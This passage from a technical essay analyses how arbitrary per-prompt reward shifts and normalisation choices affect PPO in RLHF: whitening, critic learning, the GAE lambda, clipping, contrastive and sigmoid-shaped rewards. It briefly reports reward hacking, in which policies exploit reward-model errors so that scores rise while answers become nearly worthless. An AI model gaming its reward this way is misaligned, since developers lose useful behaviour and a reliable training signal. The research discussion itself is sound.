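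| Response | Score | Whitened advantage | Score after the shift | Whitened advantage after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, better | 1 | +1 | 6 | +1.18 |
| A, worse | 0 | −1 | 5 | +0.78 |
| B, better | 1 | +1 | 1 | −0.78 |
| B, worse | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1.18 |

The shift leaves the reward model's loss at 0.31 per pair, because the gap within each pair is still 1. But PPO now reinforces A's worse response and suppresses B's better one. Without whitening, the advantages after the shift would have been 6, 5, 1 and 0, and PPO would not have suppressed B's better response. Whitening subtracts the batch mean, which in effect compares A's rewards with B's. Wu and colleagues warn against this kind of comparison because an arbitrary shift can reverse its result.

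The damage is smaller if the batch covers all possible responses. If each prompt has only two, equally likely under the policy, their probabilities can't both rise, and the net update depends on the difference between their advantages. For A that difference has fallen from 2 to 0.39, so PPO still moves in the right direction, but at about a fifth of the strength. In a language model, the two sampled responses can both become more likely while the many unsampled ones become less likely. If the batch has only one response per prompt, nothing in it offsets the push towards A's worse response.

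A shift that is the same for all prompts would cancel in this one-token example, but not in longer responses when $\lambda$ is below 1, because each token then receives a different fraction of it. In a batch of 100-token responses at $\lambda=0.95$, subtracting the mean leaves 80 per cent of the shift on each response's last token and −19 per cent on its first.

### What happens once the critic has learned the shift

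These calculations all hold the critic fixed, but in training it learns from the same rewards. Suppose it has learned to predict $V+c(x)$ at every position. With $\gamma=1$, the shift cancels from every error:

$$\delta'_t=r_t+\big(V_{t+1}+c(x)\big)-\big(V_t+c(x)\big)=\delta_t\quad(t<T),\qquad \delta'_T=\big(r_T+c(x)\big)-\big(V_T+c(x)\big)=\delta_T$$

Once the critic has learned the full shift at every position, the advantages are exactly what they would have been without the shift, for any $\lambda$. The same condition applies in Wu and colleagues' one-token illustration, so the non-invariance they prove holds only before the critic has fully learned the shift. If the critic has learned half of the shift at every position, half of the shift's effect on the advantages remains.

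With $\gamma$ below 1, the critic can no longer absorb the shift by adding the same constant to its value at every token, because later rewards are discounted more. It would have to add $\gamma^{T-t}c(x)$, which depends on how many tokens remain in the response. This rarely matters in practice because, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all training frameworks for language models set $\gamma=1$.

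How fast the critic catches up depends on $\lambda$. Its training target is its old prediction plus the advantage, so on the first batch the target for token $t$ includes only $\lambda^{T-t}c(x)$. Suppose that all responses have the same length and that the critic fits its targets perfectly after each batch. With $\gamma=1$, after $k$ such refits the part of the shift that still leaks into a token with $n$ tokens after it is

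$$\binom{n}{k}(1-\lambda)^k\lambda^{\,n-k}\,c(x)$$

At $\lambda=0.95$, the first refit removes the leak from the last token, and the leak is then largest about 20 tokens before the end, at 38 per cent of the shift. Each further refit moves this peak about 20 tokens towards the beginning and flattens it. For the first token of a 100-token response, the leak therefore rises from an initial 0.6 per cent to 18 per cent after four or five refits, then falls to about 2 per cent after ten. The leak will take longer to shrink with a real critic, which doesn't fit its targets perfectly and also has to predict the shift for prompts it hasn't seen.

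The delay is much shorter if the critic's targets use $\lambda=1$, because every target then contains the whole shift and the critic can learn it in one perfect refit. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) recommend this setting for the critic and a smaller $\lambda$, such as 0.95, for the policy. They were concerned that the final reward fades over long chains of reasoning, and a shift in that reward fades in the same way.

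Two experiments give a rough idea of how long a critic takes to become accurate, although neither isolates the effect of the shift. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), a critic started from an ordinary reward model took 20 to 30 training steps. On mathematical problems, *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) tracked a critic's explained variance, which is 1 minus the variance of its errors divided by the variance of the actual returns. This rose from −32 at the start, when the variance of the errors was 33 times that of the returns, to about 0.55 after 800 steps. Some of the remaining unexplained variance must come from chance in how each response turns out, which no critic could predict.

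The shift $c(x)$ may be one of the easier things for a critic to learn, since it is a single number per prompt, the same at every position in the response. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) finds that PPO's critics track differences between responses but fail to track changes within a response. This seriously limits how well they can assign credit to tokens, but it need not stop them from learning $c(x)$.

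Algorithms that sample several responses per prompt have no such delay. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Before the Rollout Ends* that their scores for partly finished coding attempts can all be off by the same amount within a group. Subtracting the group's mean removes that offset on the first batch.

### Starting the critic from the reward model

Theorem 2 requires the critic to have the same initial weights under both reward functions. Many pipelines don't meet that condition because they start the critic as a copy of the reward model, so replacing the reward model with an equivalent one also changes the critic's initial weights. Lambert calls this initialization the standard that InstructGPT established.

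If the two reward models differ by $c(x)$ on partial responses as well as complete ones, the two critics differ by $c(x)$ at every position. With $\gamma=1$, the leak is then zero from the first batch. The constant $b$ in the reward model's final layer, which the Bradley-Terry loss never changes, cancels exactly this way. The rest of the shift may not cancel, because equivalent reward models need to differ by $c(x)$ only on complete responses, which are all that labellers compare, and reward models are unreliable on unfinished ones.

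Training the critic before the policy avoids relying on this copy. PPO-max, the version of PPO in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), initializes the critic from the reward model and trains it before PPO begins. Yuan and colleagues generate responses from a fixed policy and train the critic on their actual returns until its loss and explained variance level off. *T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, reports a similar warm-up with one pass over a set of tasks. A critic that fits these returns has learned any shift in the reward, regardless of how it was initialized.

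The same practice can introduce a shift into training with verifiable rewards. *Tulu 3* starts the critic from a general reward model even when the reward comes from a program that checks the answer. The critic therefore starts with the reward model's arbitrary level for each prompt, which the checker's rewards don't have. If the critic's predictions are too high by $c(x)$ throughout a response, the advantages change by $-(\gamma\lambda)^{T-t}c(x)$ when $\gamma=1$. This change has the opposite sign to the one caused by adding $c(x)$ to the reward, and it lasts until the critic unlearns the reward model's level.

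### Noise without bias at λ = 1

With $\gamma=\lambda=1$, a shift that the critic hasn't learned adds the same $c(x)$ to every token's advantage. Like any baseline that depends only on the prompt, it doesn't change the average update. The importance ratio preserves this result when PPO takes several gradient steps on one batch, if there is no clipping or whitening. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015), which introduced GAE, proves more generally that at $\lambda=1$ the critic's errors don't bias the gradient, however large they are.

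The noise can still be much larger than the average update. Suppose the policy chooses between the polite and the curt reply with equal probability, and the baseline is 0.9. The polite reply has a weight of +0.6 and the curt one −0.6, and whichever one the policy samples, the update raises the polite reply's logit (its score before the policy converts scores to probabilities) by 0.3. If we add 10 to both rewards and leave the baseline alone, the weights become 10.6 and 9.4. A polite sample then raises the logit by 5.3, and a curt one lowers it by 4.7. The average is still 0.3, but it takes about 280 samples for the standard error to fall to that size.

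Rafailov and colleagues make a related argument about PPO and other actor-critic methods, which train a policy together with a critic. They rewrite the RLHF objective so that the reward appears as $r(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is the normalising sum from the closed form of the optimal policy. They interpret $\beta\log Z(x)$ as a "soft" value function of the reference policy. Omitting this term doesn't change the optimal policy, but they argue that the gradient could then have high variance and make learning unstable. A learned critic can replace the term, but it can be hard to train. Earlier work instead subtracted a baseline, the reward of a human-written response, which they consider a single-sample estimate of the term. DPO's form of the reward needs no baseline.

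Like Wu and colleagues, Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to a constant for each prompt that the algorithm has to remove. But they claim only that estimating this constant badly adds variance, which fits the calculation at $\lambda=1$ better than a claim about different outcomes would. Their argument is theoretical, and their experiments compare DPO with PPO as a whole.

The baseline $\beta\log Z(x)$ also works better at the end of training than at the beginning. Once the policy is optimal, the reward minus the KL penalty equals $\beta\log Z(x)$ for every response, so all the weights are zero and there is no noise left. At the start, with $\beta=0.1$ and the two replies equally likely, $\beta\log Z(x)$ is 1.43. The replies then get weights of +0.07 and −1.13, which are noisier than the +0.6 and −0.6 they get when the baseline is the plain average reward. Any baseline that shifts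 by the same amount as the reward cancels the shift. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gets the same invariance by measuring a policy's value relative to that of a fixed calibration policy.

### A bias towards shorter or longer responses

With $\lambda$ below 1, a reward shift that the critic hasn't learned also changes the average update. The advantage is a weighted average of partial returns minus $V(s_t)$, the critic's prediction before the token. The partial returns contain the critic's later predictions, which depend on which token the policy chose. Schulman and colleagues correctly state in the 2015 paper that a $\lambda$ below 1 introduces bias when the value function is inaccurate. Yuan and colleagues argue that the policy can use any value function at any $\lambda$ without additional bias. They drop $V(s_t)$ because it is a baseline, but this doesn't remove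 the bias from the later predictions.

The leak formula gives the direction of the bias that a shift causes. Take a point where the policy can either stop or write 20 more tokens, with $\lambda=0.95$. An unlearned shift adds all of $c(x)$ to the advantage of stopping, but only 36 per cent of it to the advantage of the token that continues. PPO therefore pushes the policy towards stopping early if $c(x)$ is positive and towards writing more if it is negative. The labellers expressed no such preference about length, and the direction of the bias can differ from one prompt to the next.

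*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same pattern for the final reward as a whole. When $\lambda$ is below 1, PPO favours shorter responses if the final reward is positive and longer ones if it is negative. The paper also reports an experiment on problems that the model always failed, so every response received −0.5. Such a constant reward contains no preferences and is purely a shift. The responses grew longer, as the formula predicts for a negative reward. This is close to a direct test, although a critic should quickly learn to predict a constant reward, and the effect should then fade.

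Developers sometimes use the same mechanism on purpose. Setting the discount $\gamma$ below 1 makes a positive final reward worth less in a longer response. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), models trained this way gave shorter responses and were as accurate as models trained without a discount, though too strong a discount favoured short answers even when they were less likely to be correct. Schulman and colleagues show that $\lambda$ acts as an extra discount on the part of the reward that the critic doesn't predict. If the critic hasn't learned a shift, a $\lambda$ below 1 therefore discounts that shift even when $\gamma=1$.

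The size of the effect depends heavily on $\lambda$, and recent work on long responses has moved from 0.95 to values much closer to 1. *Le Critique* (2026) used 0.999888 so that the first token would keep about 40 per cent of the final signal in a response of 8,192 tokens, and found that this worked significantly better than 1. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) sets $\lambda=1-1/(\alpha L)$ for a response of $L$ tokens. With $\alpha=0.4$, this gave a better trade-off than fixing $\lambda$ at 0.99, where validation performance declined, or at 1, where training was slower. Both choices also change how an unlearned shift spreads through a response, though neither was made to address the reward's level. The table shows the share of the shift that reaches the first token, with $\gamma=1$.

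| Setting of λ | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.6% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 0.99 | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0 |
| 0.999888 | 99% | 89% | 40% |
| Length-adaptive, α = 0.4 | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At 0.999888, continuing for 20 more tokens reduces the shift's weight by only 0.2 per cent, so there is little incentive to stop a short reply early. The length-adaptive setting doesn't remove the incentive, because a token gets all of the shift if the response stops there, but about 29 per cent of it if the response goes on to double its length.

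At $\lambda=1$, the length bias disappears if the implementation sums the gradients of all tokens. If it instead divides each response's loss by its length, the shift adds $c(x)\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[1/T]$ to the average gradient, and a positive shift again pushes the policy towards short responses.

### Which tokens PPO clips

PPO's clipping rule depends on the sign of the advantage (Schulman et al., 2017), so a shift can also change which tokens PPO clips. The last token of the polite reply had an advantage of 0.26. If its importance ratio has risen to 1.25, PPO clips it and the token has no further effect on the update. If the reward is lowered by 2, the advantage becomes −1.74, so PPO no longer clips the token and instead lowers its probability. At a ratio of 0.75, PPO raises the token's probability before the shift and clips the token afterwards.

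A large reward shift tends to give all the token advantages in a response the same sign. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) observes that these advantages often share a sign anyway, especially when the critic is imperfect, because the same final reward influences all of them.

The argument that a shift at $\lambda=1$ adds only noise also fails under clipping. The shift's effects on the gradient cancel on average only if every sample is included. With a large positive shift, clipping removes the gradient from tokens whose probability has already risen by more than 20 per cent, and PPO keeps raising the probability of the others. With a large negative shift, clipping removes the gradient from tokens whose probability has fallen by more than 20 per cent, and PPO keeps lowering the rest. In both cases the remaining gradient pushes the policy back towards the old one, and this push grows with the size of the shift,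 regardless of what the labellers preferred.

Runs that take one gradient step per batch never clip, so they avoid these problems. For runs that take several steps, removing the clipping is risky. On the seven simulated robot tasks in the 2017 paper, where 0 is the score of a random policy and 1 is the best result, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a KL penalty. The second average is negative because training went very badly on one task.

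## How training pipelines set the level and scale of the reward

Most pipelines subtract one number from the reward model's scores, divide them by another, or do both before passing them to PPO. Developers usually describe these steps as ways to stabilise training, but the steps also set the reward's zero point and scale, which the comparisons leave undetermined.

### What one point of reward is worth

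Under the closed form of the optimal policy, the odds between two responses to the same prompt are

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

At $\beta=0.2$, a reward gap of 1 between two responses multiplies the reference policy's odds by $e^5$, or about 148. At $\beta=0.1$, the factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Only the ratio $r/\beta$ matters, so a KL coefficient is hard to interpret without knowing the spread of the rewards. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* contrasts its own coefficient of 0.05, which proved critical for stable training, with Anthropic's 0.001, which made little difference. These coefficients differ by a factor of 50, but the relative strength of the two penalties also depends on how large the rewards were in each case.

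*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) shows how strongly raw scores can favour a tiny improvement. Suppose labellers prefer one response to a reference answer 99 per cent of the time, and another response 99.9 per cent of the time. The two scores are 2.3 apart, so the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the second response relative to the first by about 10 at $\beta=1$, and by about 11 billion at $\beta=0.1$. If the reference answer is already good, a reader would hardly notice the difference between the two responses, and the reward model probably can't measure it reliably.

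Developers can avoid choosing $\beta$ in unknown units by choosing a target KL divergence instead. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) did this in some experiments in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, because runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different KL divergences from the reference policy. Their controller raises $\beta$ when the divergence is above the target and lowers it when the divergence is below, by at most 2 per cent per update. If someone doubled all the rewards, the controller would eventually double $\beta$ too, and the optimal policy would stay the same. This would take at least 35 updates.

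Training rarely reaches the optimum, and the reward's scale also affects the path towards it. The critic's loss is a squared error, so multiplying the rewards by ten multiplies the loss by roughly a hundred. The policy's gradient is proportional to the advantages, so larger rewards act like a higher learning rate. Several common features of training weaken this effect on the policy. The Adam optimiser divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, many pipelines cap the gradient's norm, and advantage whitening divides out any common factor. None of them changes the balance between the reward and the KL penalty, because the advantage already includes both.

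Some settings are measured in points of reward, so their effect depends on the reward scale. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, a reproduction of OpenAI's early work on summarising Reddit posts, clips the critic's updates at 0.2. Once a prediction has moved 0.2 points towards its target, it stops contributing to the critic's gradient for that batch. Learning a shift of 5 points therefore takes the critic roughly 25 batches, but it would take about three if all rewards were ten times smaller.

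Other settings depend on the reward's level. The same project gives a score of −1, meant as a mild penalty, to any summary that runs out of space before its end marker. But its 6.9-billion-parameter reward model scored a supervised model's finished summary of one post at −3.4 and the human-written summary at −1.7. An unfinished summary of that post would score higher than either.

### One constant for all prompts

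The table lists the usual steps and what each does to the three quantities. "Rescales" means the step divides the quantity by the same number as everything else.

| Step | Constant shared by all prompts | Shift that differs between prompts | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean score of reference responses, once | Removes | Leaves | Leaves |
| Subtract a fixed mean, divide by a fixed standard deviation | Removes | Rescales | Sets once |
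| Divide by a running standard deviation | Rescales | Rescales | Keeps adjusting |
| Whiten each batch | Removes | Rescales | Sets anew each batch |
| Whiten each batch but keep its mean | Leaves | Rescales | Sets anew each batch |
| Subtract the mean score of baseline responses to the same prompt | Removes | Removes | Leaves |
| Take the sigmoid of the score minus a reference response's score | Removes | Removes | Compresses large gaps |

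Normalisation has been part of the method from the start. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues, who trained programs to play video games and control simulated robots from human comparisons, gave the learned rewards a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation, noting that comparisons leave the level undetermined. Ziegler and colleagues did the same for language models, setting the mean to 0 and the variance to 1 over prompts and responses from the reference policy to keep the scale consistent during training. In some runs they retrained the reward model 19 times while PPO was under way, each time with a new random final layer. Without normalisation, each new reward model could have scored responses on a different scale.

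*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI paper that the N+ project reproduced, dropped the division and only subtracted a constant, so that the human-written summaries scored 0 on average. Without the division, a gap between two scores could still be read as log-odds. OpenAI did the same for InstructGPT in 2022, using answers written by its labellers, and explained that shifting the reward doesn't change the reward model's loss.

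The N+ reproduction shows how much this constant can vary between models trained on the same comparisons. The researchers trained reward models of three sizes with four random seeds each. At 2.8 billion parameters, the average score on the validation data had a standard deviation of 2.4 points across seeds, while the spread of the scores had a standard deviation of only 0.2. The corresponding figures for the other two sizes were 0.9 and 0.09, and 1.5 and 0.08. The researchers then used the average score of the human-written summaries to correct the constant $b$ of the final layer.

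Subtracting a single constant can't remove $c(x)$, because it shifts the scores for every prompt by the same amount. If replies to one prompt score around 6 and replies to another around 0, subtracting 3 gives +3 and −3, which are still 6 points apart. The 6.9-billion-parameter reward model scored the human summary of one Reddit post at −1.7 and that of another at 1.3. Some of this 3-point difference may reflect how good the two summaries are and some may be arbitrary, but we can't tell how much is which from the scores alone.

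OpenAI's reason for the correction is that the loss ignores shifts in the reward. But the loss ignores a different shift $c(x)$ for every prompt $x$, while the correction fixes only one number across all prompts. Rafailov and colleagues blur this distinction when they write that earlier work normalised rewards to an expectation of zero "for all $x$", because the expectation in their formula also averages over prompts. Stiennon and colleagues had a human-written summary for every post, so they could have cancelled $c(x)$ completely by subtracting the score of each post's own reference summary.

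The shared constant is also the part of the reward level that matters least, because a critic that starts as a copy of the corrected reward model already includes it.

Dividing by an overall standard deviation has a less obvious side effect. The variance of scores across a whole dataset has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}(r\mid x)\big]}_{\text{within prompts}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[r\mid x]\big)}_{\text{between prompts}}$$

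The arbitrary shifts $c(x)$ affect the overall standard deviation because they change how much the average score varies between prompts. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 within every prompt and the same average for all prompts, so dividing by the overall standard deviation changes nothing. Adding shifts with a standard deviation of 2 raises the overall standard deviation to $\sqrt5\approx2.24$, so the division shrinks a gap of 1 between two responses to 0.45. At $\beta=0.1$, this gap multiplies the odds by about 87 instead of 22,000.

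Before the division, the two reward functions were equivalent and had the same optimal policy. The division turns an arbitrary difference in level into a difference in scale, so one reward function becomes a scaled-down version of the other and their optimal policies differ. Even a perfectly accurate critic can't correct this. In this respect, the preprocessing can do more harm than the PPO update that Wu and colleagues criticise, because their Theorem 2 concerns only single updates.

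### Statistics that change during training

Many pipelines compute the mean and standard deviation while PPO runs. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) gives the per-batch version for a batch of $B$ prompts with one response each:

$$\bar r_i=\frac{r_i-\hat\mu}{\hat\sigma},\qquad \hat\mu=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B} r_i,\qquad \hat\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{i=1}^{B}(r_i-\hat\mu)^2}$$

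(The paper's formula for the standard deviation squares the reward before subtracting the mean, which must be a slip.) The paper justifies the step as a way to reduce the variance of the gradient, but the batch mean is a poor baseline because it doesn't remove the differences in reward level between prompts, as the earlier example with two prompts showed.

The whitening function in the code that Ziegler and colleagues released has an optional setting that adds the original mean back at the end. The code uses full whitening for advantages and can use this setting for rewards.

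These are the per-token rewards, most of which are only small KL penalties. With mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over the tokens, the mean-keeping version turns a reward $v$ into

$$\frac{v-\mu}{\sigma}+\mu=\frac{v}{\sigma}+\mu\Big(1-\frac1\sigma\Big)$$

The first term divides the score and the KL penalty by the same number, so $r/\beta$ doesn't change. But for Llama 2, Meta whitened the reward model's scores before subtracting the KL penalty, partly to balance the two, and PPO-max also normalises the scores before adding the penalty. In both pipelines, any change in the scores' standard deviation changes the effective $\beta$.

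The second term is a constant that every token receives, and it makes the total reward depend on length. Take responses of 40 tokens with a score of 4 each, and ignore the KL penalties. The mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation 0.62, so each token costs 0.06. Ten extra tokens cost as much as a drop of 0.38 in the original score. If the scores were negative, extra tokens would earn a bonus instead. Subtracting the mean without adding it back would have cost 0.16 per token, which is presumably why the second version exists. (The calculation assumes that the padding after a finished response gets no reward.)

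The N+ researchers trained summarisation models with and without this reward whitening. The models trained with it wrote shorter summaries, which GPT-3.5, the judge, preferred less often. GPT-3.5 generally preferred longer summaries, and its preferences differed little between the models when summaries were of similar length, so whitening seems to have mainly affected length. The per-token penalty would explain the shorter summaries if the average reward was positive, but the experiment doesn't test this.

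*Secrets of RLHF* (2023) tried several other treatments on a Chinese model with 7 billion parameters. Reward scaling divides each reward by a running standard deviation and subtracts nothing. This had helped in earlier work outside language, but here PPO training followed the same course with or without it. Normalising the rewards and then clipping them to a range from $-\delta$ to $\delta$ made training steadier. Runs with a looser limit moved further from the starting policy and reached higher rewards later on, though the researchers warn that higher rewards don't mean better answers. Even with $\delta=0.3$, the metrics drifted in the direction that had preceded collapse in other runs. The researchers recommend a loose limit together with a KL penalty.

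A tight clipping limit can also remove the preferences while keeping the arbitrary part of the reward. In the example with two prompts, shifting prompt A by 5 gave whitened values of 1.18 and 0.78 for A's responses, and −0.78 and −1.18 for B's. If the program used these values as rewards and clipped them to ±0.3, both of A's responses would get 0.3 and both of B's −0.3, so PPO would have no information about which response to either prompt is better.

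Running statistics did more harm in experiments a year later. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that the running standard deviation kept growing during training, so the rewards kept shrinking, and that the policy learned better without dividing by it. Part of this growth is expected because the statistics cover the whole run, including low early scores and higher later ones. Their spread therefore grows as the policy improves, even if the spread at any one time is constant. When the KL penalty isn't divided by the same number, this has the same effect as slowly raising $\beta$.

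### Subtracting a baseline for each prompt

Shen and colleagues proposed a correction that does work prompt by prompt. Before PPO starts, the supervised model writes $k$ responses to each training prompt and the reward model scores them. PPO then receives the contrastive reward

$$r_{\text{con}}(x,y)=r(x,y)-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}r\big(x,y_j^{\text{base}}\big)$$

All the scores on the right contain the same $c(x)$, so it cancels exactly and no critic has to learn it. The extra computation is modest because the program generates and scores the baseline responses only once.

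Subtracting the baseline adds some noise. If scores within a prompt have a standard deviation of $s$, the baseline differs from the supervised model's true average by about $s/\sqrt k$. With $k=1$, the method replaces the arbitrary shift with a random one of size $s$, which stays fixed for that prompt throughout training. With $k=5$, the random shift is less than half as large.

The results roughly fit this. GPT-4 judged the responses, and people decided the cases where it was undecided. With one baseline response, contrastive rewards beat plain PPO only 3 percentage points more often than they lost to it, on both helpfulness and summaries. With five baseline responses, the margin was 28 points on summaries and 18.5 or 23 points on helpfulness (the paper gives both figures). On harmlessness, the number of baseline responses made little difference. Each test used only about 100 prompts, and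 the size of the gain varies with the automatic judge. On dialogue, one public reward model scored contrastive rewards higher than PPO 54 per cent of the time, and another did so 77 per cent of the time.

Contrastive rewards helped most on prompts where the supervised model's responses had scored low. Shen and colleagues interpret these as the hard prompts, but they could equally be prompts with a low $c(x)$, for which PPO with a poorly fitted critic would reduce the probability of good and bad responses alike. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. Shen and colleagues also argue that subtracting the baseline reduces the influence of prompts on which the reward model is unreliable. But the baseline is the same for every response to a prompt, so subtracting it doesn't change the reward gaps between responses or correct any errors in them. Lower variance, another benefit the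 paper lists, is a more convincing explanation of the improvement.

The method as a whole isn't invariant, because of one further step. Subtracting the baseline makes the rewards smaller, which Shen and colleagues compare to lowering the learning rate. To compensate, they multiply the contrastive reward by

$$\lambda_{\text{scale}}=\frac{\text{running mean of } r}{\text{running mean of } r_{\text{con}}}$$

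The factor's numerator is the average raw score, which includes the arbitrary level. Suppose raw scores average 2 and contrastive rewards average 0.5, which makes the factor 4. Adding 10 to every raw score raises the factor to 24, although the comparisons and the contrastive rewards haven't changed. At the start of training, when the policy is still the supervised model, the denominator (the average contrastive reward) is close to zero. If raw scores averaged below zero while the policy was improving, the factor as printed would be negative, and PPO would reinforce the worse responses. A ratio of standard deviations within prompts would have avoided these problems. Since plain PPO in the comparison had no such factor, the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the subtraction alone.

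### Transformations that flatten high scores

Subtraction and division keep the relative sizes of the gaps. Wang and colleagues instead ask which increasing function of the reward the policy ought to maximise. They start from the goal of drawing responses from the reference policy on condition that they are good. By Bayes' rule, this target is

$$\pi_{\text{target}}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,P(\text{good}\mid x,y)^{1/\beta}$$

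where the exponent $1/\beta$ adjusts how strongly the condition counts. The target matches the closed form of the optimal policy if the reward is $u=\log P(\text{good}\mid x,y)$. A response counts as good if it beats a chosen reference response, and the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of that. The reward to maximise is therefore

$$u(x,y)=\log\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

The transformed reward rises almost in step with $r$ below the reference score and flattens out above it. At $\beta=1$, the odds between the two responses that beat the reference 99 and 99.9 per cent of the time now change by a factor of 1.01 instead of 10.

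Wang and colleagues point out that any non-linear transformation is sensitive to $c(x)$ unless it first subtracts a reference score for the same prompt. For example, the replies to the professor score 1.5 and 0.3, and without this subtraction $\log\sigma$ turns their gap of 1.2 into 0.35. Labellers' choices are equally consistent with scores that are both 10 higher or both 10 lower, but the transformed gap is 0.00002 for the higher scores and 1.2 for the lower ones. At $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy would multiply the odds for the polite reply by 34 with the original scores, by almost exactly 1 with the higher scores and by about 160,000 with the lower ones.

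For helpfulness, the reference score is an estimate of the 85th-percentile score among 64 responses from the supervised model, which is good but achievable. For harmlessness, it is the score of a standard refusal. Wang and colleagues ran PPO on a small PaLM 2 model with a range of KL coefficients. At the same distance from the reference policy, models trained on the transformed reward won more often than models trained on raw scores, according to judges that were not used in training.

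The transformation also changes the result of adding several rewards together. Suppose one response beats the reference 90 per cent of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another beats it 45 per cent of the time on one and 99 per cent on the other. Their raw scores have the same sum, so PPO favours neither. With the transformed rewards, PPO favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8 at $\beta=1$.

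Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, leave out the logarithm. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), averages the sigmoid over $M$ responses from the supervised model:

$$r_{\text{PAR}}(x,y)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\text{ref}}^{m})\big)$$

The result lies between 0 and 1 and is the reward model's estimate of how often the response would beat one from the supervised model. It does not contain $c(x)$. A single reference response was enough for good results. Fu and colleagues argue that large rewards make the critic's regression harder, which makes the advantages erratic, and that the policy mostly exploits the reward model's errors where scores are already high.

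The PPO runs comparing PAR with other treatments of the reward used Google's Gemma2-2B and about 33,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. DeepSeek-V3 judged the trained models against the supervised model on AlpacaEval 2.0, with an adjustment for response length, and scored them on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations.

| Reward given to PPO | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
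| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Running minimum and maximum, rescaled to 0–1 | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Log-sigmoid, centred (Wang and colleagues) | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

With raw scores, the reward kept rising while the answers became nearly worthless, and the usual normalisation didn't help. Rescaling by the minimum and maximum worked almost as well as PAR, although it uses the same two numbers for every prompt and so doesn't remove the differences in level between prompts. Most of the benefit in this experiment therefore can't have come from removing $c(x)$.

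The effective KL penalty is a more likely cause. In the N+ project's reward models, the highest and lowest validation scores were about eight standard deviations apart. If the same holds here, rescaling rewards to between 0 and 1 makes them about eight times smaller than dividing by the standard deviation does, which amounts to multiplying the KL coefficient $\beta$ by eight. PAR also shrinks every gap between rewards at least fourfold, because the sigmoid's slope is never more than ¼. The comparison used a $\beta$ of 0.005 throughout, a tenth of the value in *Secrets of RLHF*. Fu and colleagues found that raising $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1 on raw scores reduced the damage. Showing that the sigmoid's shape matters would require tuning $\beta$ separately for each method. Wang and colleagues came closer to this by varying $\beta$.

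In another of their experiments, the same S-shaped functions gave higher win rates when the program first subtracted the scores of reference responses to the same prompt. This removes $c(x)$, but it also moves the average score to zero, where the curves are steepest. Subtracting one constant from the scores for all prompts would also have moved the average to zero. Without that control, it is unclear which of the two changes helped.

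PAR has little theoretical support. Fu and colleagues prove that if every token's reward is below 1 in absolute value, the variance of the return is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. This limit is a million with their discount of 0.999, and there is no limit with the usual $\gamma=1$. A single reward between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above ¼ in any case. Bounding the reward also doesn't keep the optimal policy close to the reference. At $\beta=0.005$, a difference of 0.1 in the estimated win rate multiplies the odds by $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. PAR must therefore work by slowing the policy's approach to that optimum.

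The later experiments are consistent with this. On Anthropic's dialogue data, PPO with raw scores collapsed on Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, but PPO with PAR did not. Both were stable on Qwen3-4B. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR hardly improves the best checkpoint of a run. Its main advantage is that the policy stays good for longer, so developers have more time to stop training.

PAR made less difference under GRPO, which has no critic. The paper presents this as support for the idea that PAR's main benefit is a stable critic. But GRPO also subtracts the mean of each prompt's rewards and divides by their standard deviation, so it resets the level and scale whatever transformation was applied before.

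## Why one score per response fits token-wise updates poorly

Wu and colleagues also object that PPO assigns credit token by token, although labellers judged each response as a whole. Centring or rescaling the reward doesn't resolve this. The basic policy gradient is the same whether each token or each response counts as an action, so the mismatch comes only from what PPO adds to it: the critic, a $\lambda$ below 1, per-token clipping and per-token KL penalties.

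### One gradient, two descriptions

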